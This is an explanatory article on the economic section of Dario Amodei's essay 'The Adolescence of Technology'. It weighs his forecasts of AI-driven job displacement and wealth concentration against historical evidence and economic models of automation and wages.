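# Labor substitution and wealth concentration in Dario Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology"

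## What the essay says about jobs and wealth

Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published *The Adolescence of Technology* on his personal website on January 26, 2026. The essay is about the dangers of advanced AI, and its fourth section covers the economy. Amodei argues there that AI is becoming a substitute for human labor in general and could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, such as junior positions in law, finance, consulting or software, within one to five years. He also fears that wealth may become concentrated enough to "break society".

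Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he is warning about, so he has inside knowledge of it and a commercial interest in having it seen as powerful. That interest has grown since he wrote the essay. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called the essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, but said this did not make Amodei insincere.

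Amodei organizes the essay around a thought experiment in which a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appears somewhere in the world around 2027. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about and gives five answers: the country might have hostile aims; terrorists might use it to cause destruction; a dictator or a company might use it to seize power; it might upset the world economy without doing anything hostile; and the pace of change might have destabilizing side effects. The economic risk comes fourth, under the title "Player piano", after Kurt Vonnegut's first novel (1952). The novel is set in an almost fully mechanized society where engineers and managers run everything and the workers whom machines have replaced have lost their purpose. Amodei assumes in this section that people have already dealt with the security risks, so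 his argument about jobs concerns AI that works well and does what its owners want.

The imaginary country stands for what Amodei calls powerful AI, a term from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He defines it as an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use whatever a remote worker can use, and it can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computing resources used to train it can also run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. In January 2026, Amodei saw a "decent chance" that such AI would arrive within one to two years and a very strong chance that it would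 arrive within the next few. He also acknowledged that AI might progress much more slowly than he imagined.

### Why AI might not be like the tractor

Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up economic growth greatly, perhaps to a sustained 10 to 20% a year, but he worries about how most people would earn a living in that economy. He calls the harm displacement, which means losing a job, or the tasks that made it up, to a machine. He uses the history of farming to explain why displacement has usually been temporary.

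At first a machine makes one part of a job more efficient. Better plows raised farmers' productivity, and their wages rose with it. Next, machines such as the seed drill and the threshing machine took over whole parts of the job. Farmers did a smaller share of the work, but their remaining work became more valuable because the machines' output depended on it. When machines do 90% of a job, Amodei writes, people can do ten times more of the remaining 10% and produce ten times as much. He connects this stage with the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource (here, labor) more efficiently can increase the total amount used because demand grows.

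Whether employment holds up at this stage depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose output per worker rises tenfold, the price falls to a tenth, and the elasticity stays constant at *e*. Buyers then want 10^*e* times as much, and making it takes 10^(*e* − 1) times as many workers. With an elasticity of 1, employment does not change. With 1.5 it roughly triples, and with 0.5 it falls by about two thirds. A farmer who does ten times more of the remaining tenth of the work therefore still has a full day's work only if buyers want ten times as much food.

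In the last stage, machines do nearly everything, as tractors and combine harvesters now do, and farm employment collapses. The workers move to factories, and later generations to offices. Amodei recalls that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, against a low single-digit percentage today, and that full employment returned after the disruption. Some critics had accused him of the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that any work machines take over is lost to workers. He explicitly rejects that belief. He argues that the earlier recovery had causes that AI may remove, and he would "bet pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons.

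The first is speed. Two years before the essay, Amodei writes, AI models could hardly finish a line of code; by January 2026 some programmers, including engineers at Anthropic, left nearly all their coding to AI. The change was smaller elsewhere. Kahn put the share of code written by AI in January 2026 at about 20 to 40% for most other businesses, up from practically nothing three years before. Amodei notes that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which also includes testing, managing cloud systems and improving products. His claim about speed is also limited. A fast change hurts more because people and labor markets adjust slowly, but speed alone is no reason to think that employment would never recover.

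Amodei's argument for lasting job loss depends much more on what he calls cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require different knowledge but fairly similar general abilities. If a machine took over only one of these fields, its junior staff could move to the other two, and students could change their majors. If AI enters all three together, they lose those options. New kinds of work may not help either. Farmers could move to running factory machines because farm machinery couldn't do that work, but AI that matches the general range of human abilities will also be good at the new jobs that automation would normally create. This is why Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans," meaning that it can replace people in nearly all work, including new jobs.

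He then considers which workers would lose out first. AI appears to be climbing the ability ladder from bottom to top. By his account, Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression beginning in other white-collar work. Workers can retrain when a particular skill becomes obsolete, but those whose general intellectual ability falls below AI's have no obvious course to take, and he fears that they could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". The nearest precedent he offers is skill-biased technological change, the idea that computers raised demand for skilled workers more than for others. Many economists think it widened wage inequality, though he concedes that not all of them agree.

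Amodei's remaining reason concerns the 10% of the job that machines leave to people. Suppose a machine makes widgets but a person still has to load the raw material, and loading takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand. That person can now make a hundred times as many. Gaps like this have kept people employed, but AI developers look for them and try to close them. They measure what each new model does badly, hear about other weaknesses from customers, and train the next model on tasks that expose these weaknesses. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought the technology would always have this limit. Amodei writes that developers corrected most such faults within months. If they can keep doing so, the human part of a job may disappear before demand has had time to grow.

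### The objections he answers

Amodei considers four replies to this argument. One is that diffusion, the spread of an available technology through firms and industries, will be slow. He accepts that many companies will need years to adopt AI, but he thinks this will only delay the effect on jobs, and probably not for long. Businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, he argues, and startups can either help slow companies use it or take their customers. If startups take the customers, large employers might be replaced by firms, many in Silicon Valley, that have far fewer workers, which would also concentrate wealth by region.

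Amodei also doubts that people can simply move into physical work. Machines already do much of it, he argues, driving will follow, and powerful AI could speed up the design of robots and then control them. Even if manual work stayed safe, he thinks the disruption of cognitive work alone would be larger and faster than any before it. He is less sure about jobs that call for a human touch, and his evidence there is thin. He cites the wide use of AI in customer service, reports from people who find AI easier to talk to than a therapist, and his sister's preference for Claude's bedside manner over that of her care providers during a difficult pregnancy. He admits that some tasks need a person, but asks whether there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

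The most theoretical reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade when their relative productivity differs across tasks, even if one is better at everything. Amodei accepts the principle but argues that it protects people very little when the productivity gap is enormous. As an invented example, suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 1,000 reports or answer 1,000 letters, while a person can write one report or answer five letters. In the time it takes to answer one letter, the system could write one report and the person a fifth of a report, so both can gain if the person answers letters in exchange for reports. But an hour of the person's work saves the system only 18 seconds. If handing over the letters and checking the answers takes the system longer than that, the trade is not worth making. If it takes less, the person still cannot earn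 more for the hour than 18 seconds of the system's time is worth. The example illustrates Amodei's conclusions that tiny transaction costs could end the trade and that human wages could be very low even where it continues.

Amodei is confident that the short-term shock will be unprecedented in size, but he is less sure whether the job loss would last. He grants that the labor market may be resilient enough to adapt. A few paragraphs later, however, he writes that AI will eventually be able to do everything, and in June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that enduring job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

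### The forecast of 2025 and its wording

The best-known number in the section predates the essay. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an Axios article published on May 28 and based on an interview with Amodei, reported his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20% in the next one to five years. The reporters paraphrased both figures. The closest direct quotation from Amodei describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year, the budget is balanced, and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios presented this scenario as one very possible outcome.

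The same article said employers might first stop opening new positions, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only then replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out work on their own. If events followed that order, young applicants would feel the change well before it showed up in layoffs. Axios also distinguished augmentation, in which AI helps a person do a task, from automation, in which AI does the task in the person's place. This distinction matters for all the later evidence. Anthropic's data at the time showed mostly augmentation, but Amodei expected companies to shift toward automation in as little as a couple of years.

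In the January 2026 essay, Amodei repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could "displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Elsewhere in the essay he writes of half of these jobs being "disrupted" over the same period. This is a weaker claim, because a disrupted job may survive with different tasks, so it could prove right even if the first is wrong. The end date is also unclear, since the five years end in May 2030 if counted from the interview and in January 2031 if counted from the essay. He gives no unemployment rate this time. The range of 10 to 20% does appear in "Player piano", but as a rate of economic growth.

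Amodei complains that some readers missed the time range and thought he was describing the present. He agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs when he wrote. He expects AI more capable than everyone in perhaps one to two years, but allows up to five for it to displace half of the entry-level jobs because, he explains in a footnote, the consequences of a technology may arrive a few years after the technology itself. Others have repeated the forecast in firmer terms. Kahn, who noted that Amodei had made the same prediction on stage in Davos the week before, wrote that the jobs "will be eliminated", where Amodei had written "could displace".

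To check such a forecast, researchers often start by measuring exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Exposure alone does not show whether a job will disappear, because a highly exposed worker may be using AI to augment their own work.

### Wealth and the proposed responses

Amodei treats the concentration of economic power as a separate problem from unemployment. Economists call the part of national income paid to workers the labor share, and the rest goes to owners of capital. A general labor substitute would tend to reduce that share and enrich whoever owned the machines. Amodei is most concerned with the political result. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the fact that the economy cannot run without the population as a whole. If it could, ordinary citizens would lose their leverage, and a small group might effectively control government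 policy through its wealth. He made the same point to Axios in 2025, describing the average person's "leverage through creating economic value" as the premise of democracy's balance of power.

Amodei does not object to large fortunes in themselves, and he finds it plausible that they encourage growth in normal conditions. He worries about an economy that grows by 10 to 20% a year while single individuals hold appreciable fractions of GDP. In that situation, he writes, the worry should no longer be that taxing the rich will harm innovation. He thinks wealth is already concentrating in this way, since by his estimate today's largest fortune is a larger share of the economy than John D. Rockefeller's was. He also argues that data center spending, which makes up a substantial part of US growth, is tying the government's political interests to technology companies' finances. He sees those companies'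 reluctance to criticize the government as an early sign of this.

To address job displacement, Amodei wants better data on it as it happens, and points to the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude by industry, task and location. He says AI companies should steer customers toward doing more with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer people. He thinks employers should reassign workers before laying them off, and in a much richer world might go on paying people who no longer produce economic value. He also says wealthy people have an obligation to give, and notes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Because he thinks private action will not be enough, he calls for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, and tells billionaires that if they do not support a good version of it, they will get a bad one "designed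 by a mob". He regards these measures as a way to gain time, and hopes that AI can later help people restructure markets to work for everyone. To address the concentration of power, he asks AI companies to argue with governments over policy without aligning themselves politically, and to accept that AI development must answer to the public interest. He expects taxation and a revival of private philanthropy to help with this too.

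## What earlier mechanization did to jobs

Amodei's account of farming is broadly right, but his figures are rough. His 90% for the United States counts people who lived on farms, while his 50 to 60% for Europe counts jobs in agriculture. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that only 36% of Britain's workforce was in agriculture in 1801, which is below his European range. Britain, the first country to industrialize, had therefore moved most of its workers out of farming long before the tractor, so machines that do nearly all the farm work cannot be the only reason people leave the land.

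Amodei also writes that farmers' wages, and perhaps their numbers, kept rising while machines did part of the work. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) cites estimates that output per worker in American corn, oats and wheat farming grew by 2.3 to 2.6% a year between 1840–60 and 1900–10, reaching roughly three and a half to four times its starting level. Agriculture's share of employment was falling during the same century. The number of farmers could still have grown because the whole workforce was growing, but some of that increase would then reflect a larger population and not the Jevons paradox. Higher output per worker also does not guarantee higher pay, as British workers found in the early 19th century.

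### When cheaper output creates jobs

When machines do 90% of a job, as in Amodei's example, whether everyone stays employed depends on the elasticity of demand. Bessen's model shows why. Let *A* be output per worker, *w* the wage and *L* the number of workers. In a competitive market, the price settles at the labor cost of one unit, *p* = *w*/*A*, so a tenfold rise in *A* cuts the price to a tenth if wages stay the same. The industry needs *L* = *D*(*p*)/*A* workers, where *D*(*p*) is the quantity buyers want at that price. With a constant elasticity *e*, *D*(*p*) is proportional to *p*^(−*e*), so *L* is proportional to *A*^(*e* − 1). The table applies this to the tenfold gain and to the hundredfold gain in Amodei's widget example.

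| Elasticity of demand | Quantity sold after a tenfold gain | Jobs after a tenfold gain | Jobs after a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.1 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

The dividing line is 1 because at that elasticity buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price. In this simple model all spending becomes wages, so jobs grow only if a lower price raises total spending on the product. The Jevons paradox therefore applies only to markets with an elasticity above 1. It also requires the price to fall. A firm without competitors can keep its price up and take the saving as profit, in which case it sells no more than before and needs only a tenth of the staff.

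Food was a poor candidate for this kind of protection. People spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer (Engel's law), and few households want ten times as much bread. Cloth, steel and cars did better, at least for a while. Bessen fitted a demand model to about two centuries of US data for cotton textiles and shorter series for steel and cars. In the model, people value some uses of a product more than others. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. When the price first falls from a high level, people start buying the product for many new uses, but later price drops add few.

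Bessen's estimates of elasticity fall accordingly, from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Once demand was satisfied, further productivity gains cut jobs. US makers of woven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s. The model fits the data closely, but it covers only three manufacturing industries, and demand for legal advice or software may not follow the same curve.

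These results complicate Amodei's argument about speed. Bessen points out that faster technical change creates jobs faster if demand is elastic and people still do part of the work. But rapid price cuts may satisfy demand sooner. The cotton industry took more than a century to go from adding jobs to cutting them, and a service that AI made much cheaper within a few years might make that shift far more quickly.

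The calculation also assumes that the job still needs a person. If machines can do the whole job, extra demand creates work only for machines, and elasticity no longer affects employment. Of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Other occupations, such as boardinghouse keeper, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. Bessen expected partial automation to remain the rule for another 10 or 20 years, partly because the AI of 2018 failed badly at many tasks that people do. AI has improved so much since then that this reason is now weak.

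### The telephone operators

Telephone operators are a closer precedent for Amodei's forecast than farmers are, because they held entry-level jobs and a machine took over nearly all of their work. In 1920, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by plugging in wires until AT&T, then the country's largest employer, installed mechanical switches and gave customers rotary dials. By 1940, AT&T had converted over half of the US telephone network to mechanical switching, one city or exchange at a time.

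Similar cities often switched to dial telephones years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this variation to compare more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched before 1940. After a switch, the number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80%. That removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T recruited from. Because turnover was high, Feigenbaum and Gross think the switch may have eliminated a potential first job for as many as 10 to 15% of the women in the most affected cohorts.

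Yet the employment rate did not fall among the young women who entered the labor market afterwards. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others took lower-paid jobs such as restaurant work. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages dropped significantly, though the wage data are limited. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to look for such uses.

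The women who already worked as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them through marriages and name changes by linking census records with family trees from a genealogy website. Ten years later, those over 25 at the start were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without the conversion. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. So even when a city's employment rate shows no lasting drop, it can miss most of the harm to the people who lost their jobs.

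This history is reassuring about AI only to the extent that the conditions that made the adjustment possible still hold. The change was sudden in each city but slow across the country. Mechanical switching dated from the 1880s, but *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T started to automate only in the late 1910s and took decades to do it. Young women in Lawrence could also find other work, such as typing or waiting on tables, that the dial switch could not do. AI can already write letters, and companies can adopt it in every city at once. However, Feigenbaum and Gross argue that local operators disappeared more abruptly than most occupations now at risk are likely to. They also acknowledge that the switch directly affected a much smaller share of all employment than software, robots or AI might.

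### How long wages took to follow

Amodei writes that wages rise in line with GDP once short-term disruptions have passed. In Britain, the disruption may have lasted sixty years. Between 1780 and 1840, by Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% against 90%, but had still not fully caught up by 1900. Allen calls the first period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60% to about half before recovering by 1900, and the share going to profits more than doubled.

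Allen argues that the new technology increased the demand for capital and so raised the rate of profit. Capitalists saved and invested part of their profits, but investment did not catch up with what the technology required until the middle of the century. Wages began to rise with productivity only after that. In his account, inequality was part of how the economy grew, and it ended because each worker eventually had more capital to work with.

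The figures are in dispute. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) kept Allen's earnings series but used newer estimates of British output, and found a smaller gap between output per worker and real earnings. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose 15.9% and real earnings rose 11.6%. Earnings then fell further behind, but the gap was small again by 1850.

Crafts also objects to how Allen calculated labor's share of income. Allen adjusted wages for the prices of what workers bought, which is suitable for measuring living standards, but labor's share depends on wages relative to the prices of what the economy produced. Those prices rose less because British manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper. Measured this way, labor's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. The share going to profits still grew, but at the expense of landowners.

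Crafts warns that economists who want an example of labor-saving technology sharply reducing labor's share "must look elsewhere". Since the corrected calculation uses the appropriate prices, Allen's version only weakly supports the idea that machines shift income from workers to owners. In both accounts, living standards rose slowly. Part of that slowness had little to do with machines, because the population was growing about three times as fast as it had before 1770, which in earlier centuries would have pushed wages down. Productivity also grew slowly, at just under 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770. An economy growing by 10 to 20% a year, as Amodei imagines, would be so different that we can learn little from the timing in Britain about how long workers would wait for better living standards.

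### Where the new jobs came from

Economies that mechanized kept producing new kinds of work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The paper compares successive editions of an index that the Census Bureau uses to classify the job descriptions people write on census forms. Airplane designers entered the index in 1950, for example, and wind turbine technicians in 2010.

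The 60% is approximate. The bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half of its workers held them. A new title can also mean a new specialty within an old line of work, or an old job that has become common enough to list, such as sommelier, which entered the index only in 2010. The figure shows how much work has changed since 1940, but many of the jobs with new titles did not replace jobs lost to machines.

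The index is also relevant to skill-biased technological change, Amodei's precedent for AI pushing out the least able first. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) reports that wage inequality increased in Britain and the United States after 1970 while the average real wage stagnated. Autor and colleagues found that a substantial share of new work between 1940 and 1980 appeared in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. After 1980, new work moved mainly to well-paid professions and secondarily to low-paid services, so the shift was not simply toward more skilled jobs. College graduates gained professional jobs, while for people without college, low-paid personal and health services replaced most of the lost middle-paid opportunities.

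Computers seem to have shrunk the middle of the labor market, whereas Amodei expects AI to start at the bottom and move up. Technology wasn't the only cause. Competition from Chinese imports also slowed the appearance of new job titles in exposed occupations, and many economists partly blame weaker unions and lower minimum wages for inequality. The precedent supports his worry that technology can widen inequality for decades. It is much weaker evidence for an "underclass" defined by intellectual ability, because these studies group people by occupation, pay and schooling, none of which measures ability directly.

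Amodei also writes as though automating old jobs ordinarily creates new ones. Autor and colleagues tested something close to this by matching the text of US patents to occupations. They separated automation from what they call augmentation. Automation patents resemble the tasks workers perform, such as a mail-sorting machine. Augmentation patents improve or extend what an occupation provides, such as a method for repairing fingernails. Augmentation led to new job titles and more employment in the affected occupations, while automation reduced employment and brought no new titles. Automation therefore does not automatically create new work. The telephone study is compatible with these findings, since the operators' successors found work in other occupations. Automation's job-destroying effect has also grown since 1980, while augmentation's job-creating effect has not. Autor and colleagues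 caution that their measures are too crude for a firm conclusion, and in their summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The race between automation and new work*, they write only that automation "may be pulling ahead".

In each of these recoveries, people moved into work that the new machines could not do. This is good evidence that people will have jobs as long as there is valuable work AI does not do, so Amodei's critics have a reasonable case about the next few years if the gaps in AI's abilities close slowly. But the recoveries don't show what would happen if AI learned new jobs as fast as employers invented them. The census index doesn't help here, because it adds a job title only when enough people report doing that job. Autor and colleagues note that automation may well create new tasks for machines too, and that they have no way to measure these tasks.

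## What economic theory says about AI that can do any job

Economists use the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, to study what would happen if machines left people no other work to move to. A junior lawyer, for example, looks up precedents, drafts contracts and calms worried clients. Software that drafts contracts takes over one of these tasks. It also makes legal work cheaper, which can raise the value of the tasks the lawyer still does, and it may create new tasks, such as checking the software's drafts.

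New tasks may not protect workers for long. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. This is close to what Amodei calls a general labor substitute. They divide work into very small pieces and argue that a new job only recombines existing pieces. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what output is wanted, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things before the models existed. AI that can do every piece can therefore do a new job as soon as someone invents it. The new job titles that Autor and colleagues counted fit this view, because machines at the time could do only some of the pieces.

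### Why wages can rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, output depends on the number of workers, the amount of capital *K* (which includes computers and robots) and the share of tasks Φ that machines can do. It also depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. They assume that σ is below 1, so a shortage of any necessary task holds back all the others. If σ is 0.5 and the number of workers and the general level of technology are both set to 1, output *Y* and the wage *w* are:

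*Y* = 1 / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²]

*w* = (1 − Φ)² × *Y*²

These formulas apply as long as a worker is worth more than a unit of capital. Beyond that point, people and machines are interchangeable, output is *K* + 1, and the wage is 1. The table shows the results for an economy with ten units of capital per worker.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
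| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first, automation raises wages because machines produce plenty of what they can make, and the economy still needs people for the rest. But as automation spreads, the same number of workers has to fit into fewer tasks. In this example, the wage peaks when machines can do about 70% of tasks and falls back to its starting level at 91%. So wages can collapse while some tasks still need a person. The fall can also be sudden. With σ at 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

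Investment can postpone the collapse in wages. The wage reaches its floor when Φ equals *K*/(*K* + 1), which is 91% with ten units of capital per worker and 99% with a hundred. Whether wages rise therefore depends on how fast capital accumulates compared with how fast automation advances.

Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race, all starting with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever taking over all of them, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If machines can do every task after five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last version, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves many that it cannot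 do. Wages collapse, then start growing again around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. The periods of 20 and five years are inputs based on an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023, so the model cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

In the simulations, Amodei's remark that speed alone is no reason to expect permanent job loss holds for a temporary burst of automation, as in the last version. But if some tasks always remain and their share keeps shrinking at a constant rate, the outcome depends on that rate. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, faster automation means faster wage growth until the share shrinks by 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up, so wages fall to the floor and stay there. These limits are high because the capital stock in this model economy can itself grow by 18% a year.

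One extension of the model produces something like the underclass Amodei fears. Workers differ only in the most complex task they can do, and once machines surpass a worker's limit, that worker's pay falls to the minimum. The shrinking group who can still do more complex tasks than machines earns more and more. Korinek and Suh rank workers on this single scale for simplicity and note that real workers differ in many ways, so the extension shows what would follow from Amodei's premise but is not evidence for it.

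Two other extensions have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, technology improves faster and raises the wage floor, so workers can gain even after wages collapse. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages do worse. When owners of that resource receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and reach the floor after 25, even in the slowest of the four versions. Korinek and Suh consider both extensions plausible but do not combine them in one model.

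### The most an employer would pay

Once AI can do a person's job, the price of computing power limits that person's pay. Suppose AI capacity rents for *r* dollars an hour, and a person produces a fraction *q* of what it produces in that time. An employer can replace an hour of the person's work by renting the AI for *q* hours, which costs *r* × *q*. An employer who doesn't care whether the person or the AI does the work will pay the person at most that much an hour.

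In the earlier example, a person answers five letters an hour and the AI system answers 1,000, so *q* is 0.005 for letters. For reports it is 0.001. If the system rents for $2,000 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour answering letters but only $2 writing reports. The theory of comparative advantage correctly implies that the person should answer letters, but the wage depends on *r*.

The transaction costs Amodei raises in his objection also reduce the wage a person could earn. If hiring, supervising and insuring a person costs *c* dollars an hour, the most an employer would pay is *r* × *q* − *c*. In the table, *c* is 50 cents and the rental prices are invented.

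| Hourly rent of the AI system | Wage ceiling for letters | Ceiling after a cost of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| $200 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| $100 | $0.50 | nothing |
| $20 | $0.10 | no job |

These figures are amounts of money, and cheaper AI also makes goods cheaper. If competition pushes the price of an answered letter down to the cost of having the system answer it, an hour's pay, before transaction costs, buys five answered letters whether the system rents for $2,000 or $20. When *r* falls, workers can afford less only of things whose prices do not fall with it, such as land.

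The same reasoning applies to transaction costs. If the cost of employing someone is mainly the AI's time spent checking their work, that cost falls with *r*, and the trade remains worthwhile as long as checking takes less than 18 seconds per hour worked. Insurance, legal liability and human managers might not get cheaper as *r* falls. Amodei's argument is therefore strongest where such costs are large and people are far less productive than the AI even at what they do best.

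Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar ceiling for a whole economy. In his model, AGI can do all work, including physical and social work, and computing power grows without limit. A person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replicate the most computation-heavy work that person does. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses in the paper.

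He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. Energy production is probably a bottleneck, while live performance and crafts may be supplementary. He proves that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and it would become so valuable that firms would use computing power to do it. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which does not require both sides to specialize. A very large country can make every good it needs and still trade with a small one. People may remain the only ones doing supplementary work, but only because it pays less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost.

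Wages stay positive in this economy but no longer grow with it. Output grows at the same rate as computing power, and labor's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, whereas in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Amodei's worry that citizens could lose their political leverage depends on this result, and it would apply even if no one were unemployed.

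Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This weakens the transaction-cost argument, since people whom AI companies do not find worth hiring can still work for each other. The result is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all, which resembles the first row of the table of wages above. Wages in that table also end at the level where they began. Workers lose the gains they made in between, and today's wages may include much of those gains.

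### When computing power is scarce

Defenders of human work can reply that computing power may be more valuable for other tasks than for answering letters. Computing power spent on letters can't be used to design drugs, and economists call the value of those drugs the opportunity cost of the letters. If this cost is high, it makes sense to hire people to answer the letters and use the computing power for drugs. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin relate this argument to the idea that humans might find something worth buying from ants.

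The reply is correct but incomplete. In Restrepo's model, the real value of computing power never falls to zero, because more of it always allows more production. The value of human work then depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the computers in the economy. By those estimates, existing computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, far fewer than the 50 million geniuses in Amodei's imaginary country, and computing power would have to double about 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains.

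However, comparing computers with brains is a poor guide to when AI could replace workers in particular jobs. Korinek and Suh point out that a basic computer can add two numbers in one operation, while the brain may use the equivalent of billions. If AI needed far less computation than a brain to do office work, office workers would become cheap to replace long before computers matched the computing power of all human brains.

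The effect on workers also depends on whether computing power or algorithms are scarce. In Restrepo's model, if algorithms are ready but computing power is short, firms automate a task only when they have enough capacity to make it worthwhile. Workers then move out of automated tasks gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and algorithms are the obstacle, firms adopt each breakthrough at once. Workers lose the premium they earned for a scarce skill on the day AI learns their last task, and total wages can fall. Amodei describes developers fixing a weakness within months and then running millions of copies, which is closer to the second case.

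The argument that workers as a group cannot lose also fails if people and AI need the same scarce resources. Data centers may bid up the price of electricity or land, and people in a zone without AI would pay those prices too. Restrepo expects the problem to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but this would not help a worker who rents a home and owns no land. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the danger as a worsening of people's terms of trade, meaning that what they sell would buy less of what they need, and says the average worker's losses could be large.

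### Bottlenecks and slow growth

Other economists doubt that the economy will come near full automation soon. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on our desk than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such tasks weak links, because the scarcest necessary task limits total output.

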